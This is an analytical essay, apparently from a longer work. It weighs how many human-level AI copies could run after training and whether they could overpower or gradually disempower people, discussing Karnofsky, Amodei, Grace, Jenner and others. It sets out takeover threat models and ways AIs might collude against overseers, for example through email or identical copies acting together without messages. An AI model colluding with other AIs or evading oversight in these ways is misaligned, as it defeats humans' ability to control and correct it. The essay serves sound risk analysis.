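Karnofsky's figure is about 200 times higher because he assumed 10,000 times as many training operations (10^30) and 50 times as many operations a second for each copy (10^14). Dividing 10,000 by 50 gives 200. He adapted both numbers from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, who used the human brain and other biological comparisons to estimate how much computing human-level AI would take.

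According to Karnofsky's footnotes, 10^30 operations is about ten times Cotra's central estimate of the computing available for training in 2036, the approximate date of his scenario. He also assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing in her central estimate. Both choices raise the number of copies. But he notes that her central assumptions, taken together, would raise it further, because under them human-level AI arrives later and takes much more computing to train. A critic who tried to make the scenario realistic for 2036 calculated that 10^30 operations would cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's annual output.

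Leading developers now train their models with far less than that. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company used under 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released this year, including some that advanced the frontier. The forum user backslashN adds in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this total includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the models in the Claude Opus 4 series have about 450 billion active parameters. If so, each copy takes 4.5 times as much computation to run as in the example above.

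| Assumptions | Training operations | Operations per second per copy | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's scenario | 10^30 | 10^14 | 320 million |
| 100 billion active parameters, 10 tokens a second | 10^26 | 2 × 10^12 | 1.6 million |
| 450 billion active parameters, 10 tokens a second | 10^26 | 9 × 10^12 | 350,000 |

None of these Claude models can do everything a remote worker does, so the lower rows show what would happen if a future model could do so and cost no more to train. Cheaper training makes Karnofsky's calculation less alarming because a smaller training budget pays for fewer copies. But it doesn't reduce the world's stock of chips, so the same number of copies could run on all of them.

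The least certain assumption is that a copy producing 10 tokens a second does as much work as one person. That rate is about 450 words a minute, roughly three times the speed of speech. But AI models do much of their reasoning by writing it out, so a copy might write thousands of words before taking a step that a person takes without writing or saying anything. If a copy needed ten times as many tokens as assumed to match a person's output, 1.6 million copy-years would equal only 160,000 person-years.

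### Millions at once

Copy-years also don't show how many copies can run at the same time. If training took a month, the same machines could run twelve times as many copies at once as the number of copy-years, for as long as the owner kept them on. In the 100-billion-parameter example, that is about 19 million copies. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* estimates that, unless training comes to need much less data, the world will always be able to generate at least 23 million tokens a second from any model it can afford to train. At 10 tokens a second per copy, that is 2.3 million copies, far more than the number of human AI researchers working at any moment.

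In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly expects that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the size of the computing clusters projected for about 2027, and he calls the copies together a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

But speed and numbers draw on the same computing power. The machines that could run 19 million copies at 10 tokens a second could run 1.9 million at ten times that speed, or 190,000 at a hundred times. "Millions" is therefore plausible at the lower end of Amodei's range of speeds, but running millions at the upper end would take a larger cluster or a model that needs less computing power.

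Amodei asks readers to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a country of 50 million people appears somewhere in the world, all of them much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman and able to take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He thinks such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. This claim is much less surprising than Karnofsky's, because Amodei's AIs are more capable and faster than people, as well as numerous. Someone could accept it and still doubt that 50 million ordinary remote workers would have much chance of taking over the world.

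*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* explicitly links the two thresholds. It suggests that a million AGIs might together form a collective superintelligence, which the developer would probably have as soon as training ended. Whether they would form one depends heavily on how well the copies work together and how much their ideas differ.

### Beyond one training run

The computers used to train AIs are only a small part of what AIs could run on. *Counting AGIs* compares earlier estimates of the first AGI population. A comment on it argues that the number of AGIs a training cluster can support would matter only for a few months, until AGIs were running on most of the world's computing power. An exception would be a company or government that kept its AGIs contained and quickly used them for something decisive.

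*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimated that OpenAI already had enough hardware to run tens of millions of "digital workers", though only on a narrow set of tasks. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Jason Li and Lynette Bye, Epoch AI, October 2026) said that the chips and data centres companies are building could support more AI agents than the roughly 160 million workers in the United States.

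So Karnofsky may be about right on the total number of copies, even though he greatly overestimated how many one training run would support. The difference matters because he imagined several hundred million copies of a single system, all held by its creator. If the copies are instead spread over the world's data centres, they will include different models and have many owners.

A single developer could try to catch up by running more copies. Karnofsky expects the copies to pay for this themselves, but the hardware takes time to build. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, going from 1.6 million copies to 320 million would take between seven and eight doublings, or about four and a half years. More efficient software would shorten this, but competition for chips would lengthen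 it. Epoch AI also finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, so the copies would have to outbid paying customers.

A reader of Karnofsky's post raised a simpler financial problem. A developer that rents its computers and spends 99% of its budget on training has almost nothing left for running the model. Karnofsky replied that somebody who had raised the money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once it had worked, and that computing keeps getting cheaper, so before long someone would be able to afford both training and running the model. This seems right for a model that can do any remote worker's job, since investors have put a lot of money into much less capable systems.

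### Work for several hundred million

The critic who examined the 2036 scenario also doubted that anyone could use so many new workers within a year. He asked readers to imagine a manager at a commodity trading firm who suddenly gets a hundred, a thousand or a million new staff. The manager has to write job descriptions and set up a hierarchy, because no one can direct that many people personally. A thousand robots in a mine, or a million drones watching over a city, might be fairly easy to manage, but a thousand office workers are harder because they have to do things in the right order, avoid undoing one another's work and tell customers and regulators the same thing.

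Earning money also takes time. A design for a new product or medicine isn't worth much until someone has built prototypes, run trials, won regulatory approval and found customers, and much of this involves dealing with people. The critic expected the first developer's monopoly to last only six months to two years, during which competitors would lobby to hinder it. Its AIs could produce many inventions in that time and still bring in little revenue.

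He saw ways around these problems. Investors might lend against a portfolio of promising inventions. More capable AIs could supervise the others, and companies would have years to prepare if weaker systems arrived first. Research may split into separate projects more easily than trading does. He also concluded that an AI takeover was plausible without such large numbers.

His objection is persuasive about the economy, and it also bears on the number of copies, because few owners will pay to run copies that have nothing useful to do. It is less reassuring about an attack. A company has to coordinate its staff to make a product that people will buy, whereas copies searching for security flaws can work separately, and a few successes among millions of attempts may be enough. Governments also might not wait for products. The critic thought that states racing one another would put AIs to work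 on weapons, surveillance and the seizure of resources before science. More AIs would then have access to weapons, even though fewer would have profitable jobs.

### Which side the copies are on

Many companies and governments will own AIs, so each owner's AIs might hold the others' in check. Suppose five companies run 20 million copies each. If one company's copies turn on people, there are 80 million others to help stop them. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable objection to many stories about dangerous technology, but thinks it fails if AIs in general have different goals from people and are willing to side with one another. All 100 million copies would then be on the same side, and it wouldn't matter how many companies owned them. He says the outcome would depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of people.

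The total number of AI copies is therefore much less informative than it first appears, because the same 100 million copies could be humanity's main defence or its main enemy. Wide ownership also protects people only if the owners' AIs are loyal, or at least disloyal for different reasons.

Karnofsky thinks it reasonably likely that AIs would have much in common, since developers build them by very similar methods, which may make them more like one another than like people. A reader countered that if AIs pursue their goals single-mindedly, even a small difference in their goals might break up an alliance. People might exploit a rivalry between AIs, or at least gain time from it. But the reader also compared people in that situation to animals during human wars, which sometimes benefit but have no say in the outcome.

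Another critic argued that companies would use AI to oversee their AIs quite effectively. Each owner could examine its own AIs with every tool available, the critic said, while AIs belonging to different owners would have no obvious way to inspect one another. Karnofsky answered that people shouldn't take such effective methods of controlling AI for granted, and that he was discussing only what AIs could do if they were set on defeating people.

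The critic replied that the two questions can't be separated, because nearly every method that would help AIs trust one another would also help people check on them. If an AI can verify that another AI means to rebel, its owner can probably verify it too. In a footnote to his post, Karnofsky had suggested that AIs could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to one another. The critic asked what would stop a person from reading the messages, or from posing as an AI and asking about the plans.

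The critic's argument is stronger than Karnofsky's when the AIs come from different developers. Karnofsky can assume hostile goals for the sake of argument, but he can't also assume that the AIs could coordinate, because coordination is an ability, and how hard it is depends partly on what people do to prevent it.

The reply is weaker for copies of one model. If every copy would respond to the same opportunity in the same way, they could act together without sending any messages for an overseer to read. The most dangerous group would then be the largest set of copies of a single model. That set is smaller than the total number of AIs but could still include tens of millions.

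### Mutinies that fail

Even AIs that share a grievance might fail to act on it together, a commenter argued in a discussion with AI safety researcher Erik Jenner. Jenner and a co-author had defended the case for AI risk against Katja Grace's counterarguments, arguing that AI will keep improving until it can disempower humanity. The commenter replied that the level of capability this requires keeps moving, because people will get better at controlling AI and can use some AIs to restrain others.

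His example was soldiers. Weapons have made each soldier far more powerful over the centuries. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 men, and far fewer could probably do it with modern weapons. By Jenner's reasoning, one soldier should eventually be able to take over the world. Yet no soldier today can take over even a small city alone, because everyone else has modern weapons too. The nearest thing is a military coup, which requires many soldiers to join in. Many coups fail because the plotters can't organise them. They have to recruit in secret and trust people who are breaking promises to someone else by joining.

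A reader of Karnofsky's post similarly compared a large population of human-level AIs working for people to a population of slaves. The reader argued that slave revolts have usually failed and that the AIs' owners would see the danger and take precautions.

These precedents show that numbers alone aren't enough. Enslaved people outnumbered their owners in many places and still lost, usually because the owners had the weapons and could stop them from organising. But the precedents are a less reliable guide to AI. Human plotters fear most that a recruit will inform on them, and copies of one model may be much better than people at predicting what their fellow conspirators will do. AIs might also hold the weapons, if armies give them control of drones and other equipment.

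Karnofsky compares an AI takeover to a civil war or a revolution when he discusses warning signs. He expects some, but notes that people in a revolution go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. One reader replied that warnings should be more useful against an AI takeover than in a civil war, because a takeover would threaten nearly everyone instead of dividing people. The reader conceded that humanity's record of uniting against global problems is far from perfect.

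### Losing control without a revolt

Jenner admitted that his essay hadn't dealt well with the point about coordination. He expects AIs to become fairly likely to collude eventually, but doubts that this is the most important question, because people could lose control without any conspiracy. AIs might work within the system, without noticeably breaking laws or openly harming anyone. People would still own the economy on paper, but would find it increasingly hard to get the results they wanted, perhaps without realising it for some time. AIs would then collectively determine the future, even if they were bad at cooperating against humanity and none of them could take over alone.

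The commenter wasn't sure that this would be worse than the present. People already deal with companies and governments that are in effect smarter than they are and sometimes trick or exploit them. Clever marketing had led him to buy a few bad products, but he was still much better off than he would have been in the Stone Age, when people had more direct control over their lives.

Jenner answered that the trend might not continue. A company that pursues sales, an imperfect measure of what customers want, usually serves its customers up to a point. If AIs pursued such measures much harder, the results might get better for a while and then much worse. He didn't claim to know whether, in marketing, people would have AIs that protected them from manipulative advertising or everyone would eventually meet persuasion that did irreparable damage.

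This answers the objection that AIs would fail to coordinate, but it doesn't support Karnofsky's argument, because a gradual loss of control isn't defeat in his sense. It also requires only more copies than people can supervise, rather than enough to overpower people in an uprising. With one supervisor for every hundred copies, 1.6 million copies would require 16,000 supervisors, and 320 million would require 3.2 million. Each supervisor would still have to judge the work of a hundred AIs as capable as himself.

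## Does human power come from individual minds or from society?

Introductions to AI risk often start from the idea that humans dominate the planet because they are more intelligent than other animals, so anything more intelligent than humans would come to dominate humans. Bostrom's 2009 essay *Superintelligence* credits humanity's position to the "unique ingenuity of our brains". In a 2022 essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace argues that this reasoning confuses one person with a society, and that people are powerful mostly because they share their discoveries, accumulate them and work together. If she is right, an AI that matches or slightly exceeds one person gains very little power from that alone.

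Karnofsky's scenario relies on hundreds of millions of copies to make AI that matches one person dangerous. Grace argues against the bolder belief that a few systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human could quickly take over or destroy the world.

### A genius in the Stone Age

Grace compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary American of today. Alice could spend a whole day fetching water, while Bob can have drinks delivered from other continents, along with furniture and electronics. Intelligence produced much of what Bob has, but it was mostly the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob also coordinates with far more people through banks and instant messaging, while Alice can hope at best for an occasional meeting of several tribes.

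Intelligence might still be a huge advantage among people who share the same knowledge. Grace doubts even this, because today's geniuses live much like everybody else. By a rough estimate she cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Someone twice as clever as any other human would have a larger share of the technology that anyone can buy, but not technology twice as good. This is reasonable evidence about clever people but weak evidence about minds far outside the human range, because those minds could do things that no employer has ever been able to hire anyone to do.

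Grace's best-known example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his ability. She finds it plausible that the project would have taken twice as many person-years without certain people, though the people she has in mind are mostly those who ran things. She concludes that if a hundred thousand people can together make a fantastic new weapon, there is no reason to expect an entity somewhat smarter than one person to make a better one, and that anyone who expects this is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

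That factor is a poor measure of how much thinking the bomb required. Most of the project's workers built and ran the plants that produced its uranium and plutonium, and far fewer designed the weapon. An AI without a body would therefore have fewer people to match than Grace suggests, but it would still need people to build the plants. Her conclusion still holds, because there were thousands of designers.

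### Knowledge that nobody could invent alone

Grace refers readers to *The Secret of Our Success*, a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, for the claim that people succeed by pooling knowledge, though she admits she hadn't read it. Henrich and his colleagues study cumulative culture, the build-up of knowledge over generations until it exceeds what any one person could work out in a lifetime.

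Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, ask readers to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. To survive, they would need clothes sewn with sinew thread from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They would also need to build a snow house, carve a lamp that burns seal fat, find seals' breathing holes, and make a powerful bow without suitable wood. The local Inuit knew how to do all this, but Boyd and colleagues doubt that any newcomer could work it out alone.

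The British explorer John Franklin and his crew came close to testing this when their ships became trapped in the ice off the island in 1846. They had an extensive library, three years' food and about two years to learn how to live there, but they all died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. Nothing suggests that his men were cleverer than Franklin's, but he went to the Inuit for help. They taught him to hunt seals, drive dog sleds and sew clothes from skins, and his expedition survived.

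Groups can also lose knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older, most knowledgeable members of an isolated Inuit group in northwest Greenland. The survivors remembered that their people once had kayaks and bows, but for about 40 years they couldn't make them. They adopted both again as soon as Inuit migrants from Baffin Island showed them how.

People can benefit from knowledge that none of them understands. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people can't taste small amounts that are harmful over many years. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* describes how people make it safe by leaching and toasting it at length. A clever individual who judged by taste would skip some of the work and slowly poison his family. According to the paper, a whole population with fairly weak individual intelligence can, over generations, produce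 things far more sophisticated than any single genius could invent.

In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) extend the argument to modern inventions. More than one person independently came up with calculus, the telephone and natural selection, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already in circulation. They also cite research on US patents from 1880 to 1940, which found that counties with more people produced more innovations per person. On this view, the same inventor will seem more creative in a larger community.

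### What the critics dispute

The link between population size and innovation is much less secure than the rest. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues challenged the models behind it. Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016) summarises their finding that no archaeological data show population size directly affecting how fast a society's technology develops. The models' supporters often cite Tasmania, whose people lost tools after the sea cut them off from mainland Australia, but the critics found that its record doesn't fit the models either.

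Other evidence is mixed. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. But *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a later tally by Collard's group in which more than two-thirds of tests failed to support the population-size hypothesis. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food or other resources predicts tool complexity better than population density does. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* adds that music and language don't clearly evolve faster in larger populations, and that large groups can be less innovative than small ones.

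Franklin's men lacked knowledge that the Inuit had inherited, whether or not larger groups invent more, so this criticism doesn't show that human power comes from individual minds. It is a bigger problem for people who expect a million copies of an AI to innovate as much as a million people, because they rely on the link between group size and invention, which is the weaker half of the research.

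The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), gives individual reasoning a larger role. He argues that people use cause-and-effect reasoning to invent traps, weapons and ways of removing poisons within their own lifetimes, whereas plants and animals can improve their defences only by evolving. He describes Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon who had smoked out an armadillo's burrow but couldn't find the animal. One hunter tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the tunnel and twirled it while the others listened at the surface for the noise. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo on the first try.

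The vine was a clever improvisation, but the hunters already knew how to recognise an active burrow and which fuel gave the most smoke, and several of them had to listen and dig. Pinker accepts this, and argues that intelligence, language and cooperation evolved together because each made the others more useful. Boyd and colleagues think the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, but they dispute that this is enough to explain humanity's success.

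Bostrom attributes more of human power to individual brains. In his 2014 book, he notes that hunter-gatherer bands isolated from modern society still have skills far beyond those of other animals, and he takes this as evidence that human achievements depend substantially on the design of individual brains. He concedes in a footnote that the example is hard to interpret, because even an isolated band belongs to a larger group that includes its ancestors, who passed down what they knew through language. The Greenland group that lost its kayaks shows how much that inheritance matters, since its members still had ordinary human brains.

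Brains and culture are hard to separate because each is nearly useless without the other. No amount of Inuit teaching would enable a chimpanzee to build a kayak, and a human with no teachers probably couldn't build one either. Differences between species therefore depend heavily on brains, but what sets individual people apart depends on what others have discovered. An AI that has learned from much of the world's writing has already crossed the gap between chimpanzees and people. To dominate humans as humans dominate chimpanzees, it would need a second advantage of similar size, and being somewhat better than the best person is not evidence that it has one. It would also have to compete with a species that already shares knowledge and coordinates on a large scale, which early humans never had to do.

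### What AI can inherit, and what people can withhold

Grace concedes that AI could get most of the first of Bob's advantages, humanity's accumulated knowledge, by reading the internet. Some knowledge isn't written down, such as habits people copy from one another, or the design work built into a factory, which benefits the owner whether or not they understand it. But she thinks AI could probably learn from these sources too, if people gave it the same opportunities they give one another. Her best guess is that AIs will easily outdo people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating, and she accepts that this may make them even better able to compete with people than their individual intelligence suggests.

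According to an essay on superintelligence published by Edge, AI has the further advantage that each new copy can start with everything its predecessors learned. Bob needed about twenty years to learn a tiny fraction of what his society knows. So Alice, who had almost nothing to learn from, is a bad comparison for modern AI.

Bob's other advantage is what his society allows him to do. He can take a job, own property, sue someone who cheats him and vote. Writers on AI call such things affordances, meaning what a system is allowed and equipped to do, including its accounts, money, tools, legal rights and positions. Two people with the same mind and education have very different amounts of power if one is president and the other is unemployed. Grace points out that people may choose not to give AI many affordances.

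Human households get technology by selling their labour and buying what they need, rather than by building their own. AI labour will probably be sold as well, but AIs don't need wages to motivate them, so the money will go to their owners. An AI could then do brilliant work for years without becoming any more powerful. Grace allows for small exceptions. An AI hired to write advertisements might, for instance, write ones that sell the product and also slightly further its own aims. She also expects distrust to hold AI back, since an employer who can't tell what an AI values has a reason to prefer an equally able person.

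Withholding affordances as a defence also makes AIs less useful. An AI that can't spend money can't order supplies, and one that needs a signature for every decision can't act faster than the person who signs. Owners will therefore be tempted to grant more affordances, especially if their competitors do. One reply to Grace argued that keeping AIs subordinate would take harsh rules enforced worldwide, including limits on the wealth they could hold and a way to detect powerful people secretly acting for them. Another pointed out that human distrust would stop mattering once AIs could start their own companies and had to trust only each other. Grace herself imagines persuasive AIs that people can't stop from communicating, with a constant risk that someone will willingly hand them power.

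Affordances are therefore part of what makes anyone powerful, but how long they protect people depends on how strictly people limit AI's access to them. They also weaken the link between ability and danger, since a mediocre AI in charge of a power grid could do more damage than a brilliant one that can only answer questions.

### People with the same tools

Grace next argues that human ability will rise, because people will have AI tools too. AI agents pursuing their own goals would have to surpass people who use the best non-agentic AI available, which is much harder than surpassing people without it.

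Grace gives three reasons why an agent might still have an advantage over a person with a tool. There may be no equivalent tool, if training can't produce the ability without also producing an agent. An agent can keep the final goal in mind at every step, while a tool handles only its part of the work. And using one's own ability is smoother than using a tool. Grace thinks the last advantage matters mainly for small, quick tasks. People who are good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but for a large financial decision anyone can take the time to find a calculator. Agents might therefore have little advantage in large, important projects such as advanced science.

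*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* supports this view. It compares large models with earlier technologies that helped people learn from one another, beginning with language, and presents this comparison as more useful than worrying about superintelligent agents. If the comparison is right, AI adds to the shared stock that makes Bob powerful, and people as a whole become harder to overpower.

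The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the obvious recent test, because Levent Alpöge and Claude found it through the kind of partnership Grace had in mind. But by Alpöge's account, Claude far outpaced him once he had pointed it towards the right idea. If the human share of the work keeps shrinking, a person with an AI tool will eventually do no better than the tool alone.

In that case, people might still keep up with a hostile AI by using equally capable AIs against it. Grace's rising bar is a good reason to expect AI's advantage over people to grow slowly in ordinary economic life, but it applies in a takeover only if people's tools keep working for them.

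### Societies of AIs

A commenter on Grace's essay replied that if human groups are so much more capable than individuals, groups of AIs should be too, and that her argument stops being reassuring by the time there is a society of trillions of AIs. Grace acknowledges that her argument doesn't rule out great progress by a group of AIs whose combined ability exceeds that of many people.

Genewein and colleagues consider groups of AGIs a plausible route from AGI to superintelligence. A modern research institute can solve problems across several fields that no single polymath could, and they expect groups of AGIs to outperform single AGIs in a similar way.

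In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) start from nearly the same premise as Grace and expect a dramatic change. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what they did for the economy, so the system was in effect more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and they want institutions in which AIs check one another, much as branches of government do.

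They also report that some individual models already behave a little like groups. When developers train models by rewarding only correct answers, the models start to write out arguments between different points of view before reaching a conclusion. Strengthening this habit made them more accurate on hard problems. A single AI may therefore have some of the benefits of a committee, although all its points of view come from the same training data.

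Holme (2026), in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, is unconvinced by the argument that AI agents will become collectively intelligent by socialising because humans did. Caution is reasonable, since people took thousands of years to develop courts, markets and universities, and AIs may need to change these institutions before they can use them.

Still, copying makes Grace's factor of a hundred thousand look much smaller. If 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project for three years, it took 300,000 person-years. On the earlier example figures, the computing used to train a model with 10^26 operations could run 1.6 million copies for a year, more than five times as much labour. If a copy needs ten times as much text as assumed to do a person's work, the total falls to 160,000 person-years, or about half the project. Neither total includes workers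 to build the plants, and both assume that the copies can organise themselves as well as the project's managers organised people. But the number of workers would no longer be the main obstacle.

### Later, or never?

In a detailed 2022 reply to Grace, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein argued that people will keep building more capable AI systems until some of them can disempower humanity. They therefore thought it didn't matter much whether slightly superhuman AI would be dangerous, and didn't try to show that it would be.

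Jenner and Treutlein expect that people will eventually want something more difficult than disempowering humanity, and will build AI that can do it. Some goals, such as preventing all disease, are hard in themselves, and others become harder through competition. An AI that places political advertisements well enough to win an election may be harmless, but once the other party has one too, each side needs an AI that can beat the other's. Jenner and Treutlein agree that people won't knowingly build systems that lead to disaster. But people might not notice that things were going wrong, or their methods of controlling AI might work well up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail.

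This is a good argument that AI won't stop improving at the level of one person, but it is less convincing about what more capable AI could do, because it treats difficulty as a single scale. The Riemann hypothesis was harder than anything an ordinary employee does, yet the systems that can help to prove it still can't replace the employee. An AI that prevented all disease might be similarly uneven in its abilities, or might consist of many specialised systems and laboratories, none of which could take over anything.

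Grace also tests the case for AI risk by replacing "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that don't fully match those of society, and they can do far more than any individual, but few people expect them to end civilisation, so surpassing individuals can't be enough to make something an existential threat. Jenner and Treutlein answer that AI might grow more powerful than humanity but a corporation can't, because it contains relatively few people, who only partly share its goals and lose a lot through poor coordination. This explains why AI could be worse than corporations, but Jenner and Treutlein also concede Grace's main point, since the danger they describe comes from surpassing humanity as a whole.

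The commenter who compared AIs with soldiers pointed out that defences will improve too. Jenner replied that he expected AI to improve much faster than people's skill at dealing with it, which presumably has a limit. AI could help defenders get past that limit, but only if people can use some AIs to supervise more capable ones. Jenner didn't think anyone yet knew how to do that well enough.

When AIs could take over depends on how fast their ability and the defences against them each grow. Suppose AIs have a thousandth of the ability they would need for a takeover, and their ability doubles every year. If defences stay the same, AIs reach the required level in ten years. If better defences raise that level by 40% a year, it takes about 19 years. If defences also double every year, AIs never reach it. Jenner and Treutlein's argument shows that AI's ability will probably keep growing, but a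 takeover becomes possible only if that ability grows faster than the defences do.

Grace's conclusion is mainly about timing. She gives reasons to expect that AI of roughly human ability won't destroy the world immediately or gather power as easily as people imagine, but she accepts that more powerful systems might take control in the long run. She thinks a long period with only a little advanced AI would help, because people would gain experience with AIs' attempts to gain power while those attempts were still weak. The commenter who raised the example of soldiers was less confident, and worried that society might adapt too slowly even with years of clear warning.

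The warning time may also be shorter than Grace suggests. A developer with one AI as capable as a person could soon run a million copies of it, so much of the delay would be the time the copies took to learn to work together as well as people do.

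## What changes when many copies of an AI work together?

A million copies of an AI as able as a person wouldn't automatically do the work of a million people. They would have to divide the work, pass on what they learned and catch one another's mistakes, all of which takes time away from the job. Groups of people have the same problem, which researchers have studied for over a century.

### What makes a group of people able

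Copies of an AI may never slack off when working together, as people can, but they would still have to coordinate their work. In the 1880s, the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann had men pull on ropes, alone and in groups. By the usual account of his results, eight men together pulled only about four times as hard as one man alone. Later experiments traced part of the loss to poor timing and part to people making less effort when others were pulling too.

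Mental work also requires people to keep one another informed. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) begins with a warning from Frederick Brooks, who managed a large software project at IBM in the 1960s, that adding people to a late project makes it later. Newcomers need teaching, and n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may have to talk, so 5 people form 10 pairs and 50 people form 1,225. Large organisations divide people into departments so that most pairs never need to talk.

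In 2010, the psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues tested whether groups have something like general intelligence. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for over 40% of the variation. The members' own intelligence predicted this factor only weakly. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions and shared speaking turns roughly equally.

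Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed this in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, they found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and that turn-taking didn't help. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data the same year and doubted that a general group factor existed. Woolley and her colleagues replied in 2021 with 22 studies of more than 5,000 people, in which how a group worked together again predicted its performance better than its members' skill did.

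If Bates and Gupta are right, a more capable model should make a more capable team almost automatically, but if Woolley is right, developers may also have to train models to collaborate. The evidence on both sides comes mostly from small groups doing short tasks, so we can't tell from it how a million copies would perform.

### Three limits on numbers

Some jobs have steps that must happen one after another. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed for computers with many processors, gives the most that extra workers can speed up such a job:

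S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here n is the number of workers and p is the share of the job they can do in parallel. If 5% of the job must be done in sequence, p is 0.95 and no number of workers can finish the job more than 20 times as fast as one worker.

A second limit is diminishing returns, which economists often describe with a power of n:

output = n^β

If β is 1, twice as many workers produce twice as much. If β is 0.5, it takes four times as many workers to double the output, and a million copies produce a thousand times as much as one copy.

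Shared errors limit what copies gain by voting on a question, because only the errors they don't share cancel out. If ρ is the correlation between any two copies' errors, the effective number of independent judgements is:

n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives the effective number of independent votes from the variance of the average vote. If the correlation between votes is ρ, this variance is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent votes, so n correlated votes are only as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 copies count as about 10. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many judges there are.

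| Number of copies | Greatest speedup, 5% in sequence | Output if β = 0.5 | Independent judgements if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 32 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 1,000 | 10.0 |

These limits apply to people as well as AIs, so they offer little reassurance about large numbers of AIs. On the job where 5% of the work must be done in sequence, 300 copies could work 18.8 times as fast as one copy, while all 8 billion people could work at most 20 times as fast as one person. If each copy is as able as a person, a few hundred copies would nearly match all of humanity on that job.

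Diminishing returns have a similar effect. With β at 0.5 for both sides, 8 billion people do as much work as about 89,000 would without diminishing returns, and humanity's lead over a million copies falls from 8,000 times to 89 times. Copies that were each 89 times as productive as a person would close that gap. The comparison changes if one side organises itself better. If β were 0.6 for people and 0.5 for copies, a million copies would match only 100,000 people.

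AI could also get around part of Amdahl's limit by thinking faster. If each copy works ten times as fast as a person, the sequential steps also go ten times as fast, and a group's maximum speed rises from 20 to 200 times that of one person. Faster thinking doesn't help when a sequential step involves waiting for something physical, such as a crop to grow or a patient to recover.

Shared errors are the limit most likely to give people an advantage over copies. Twelve people whose errors had a correlation of only 0.02 would be equivalent to 9.8 independent judges, about as many as the thousand copies. But the formula applies to pooled judgements. If a thousand copies each translate a different document, shared errors don't reduce the number of documents translated.

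### How alike are the copies?

The correlation between real models' errors is often much higher than 0.1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each judge was wrong about a third of the time. Together, the nine counted as only about two independent judges, which implies an average correlation of around 0.44.

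These were different models from competing companies. Copies of one model are probably more alike, and *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) warns that when agents share a model and prompt, the errors they have in common can outweigh any gain from combining their answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers hundreds of models and reports that they often choose the same wrong answer. Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though no public information links them. More accurate models also had more correlated errors. This is a reason to doubt that progress will make copies' judgements more independent, although more accurate models also make fewer mistakes.

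Creative work might suffer in the same way. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give strikingly similar answers even to open-ended requests. Its best-known example is that responses to a request for a metaphor about time fall into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined those responses in several ways in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and didn't find the two clusters.

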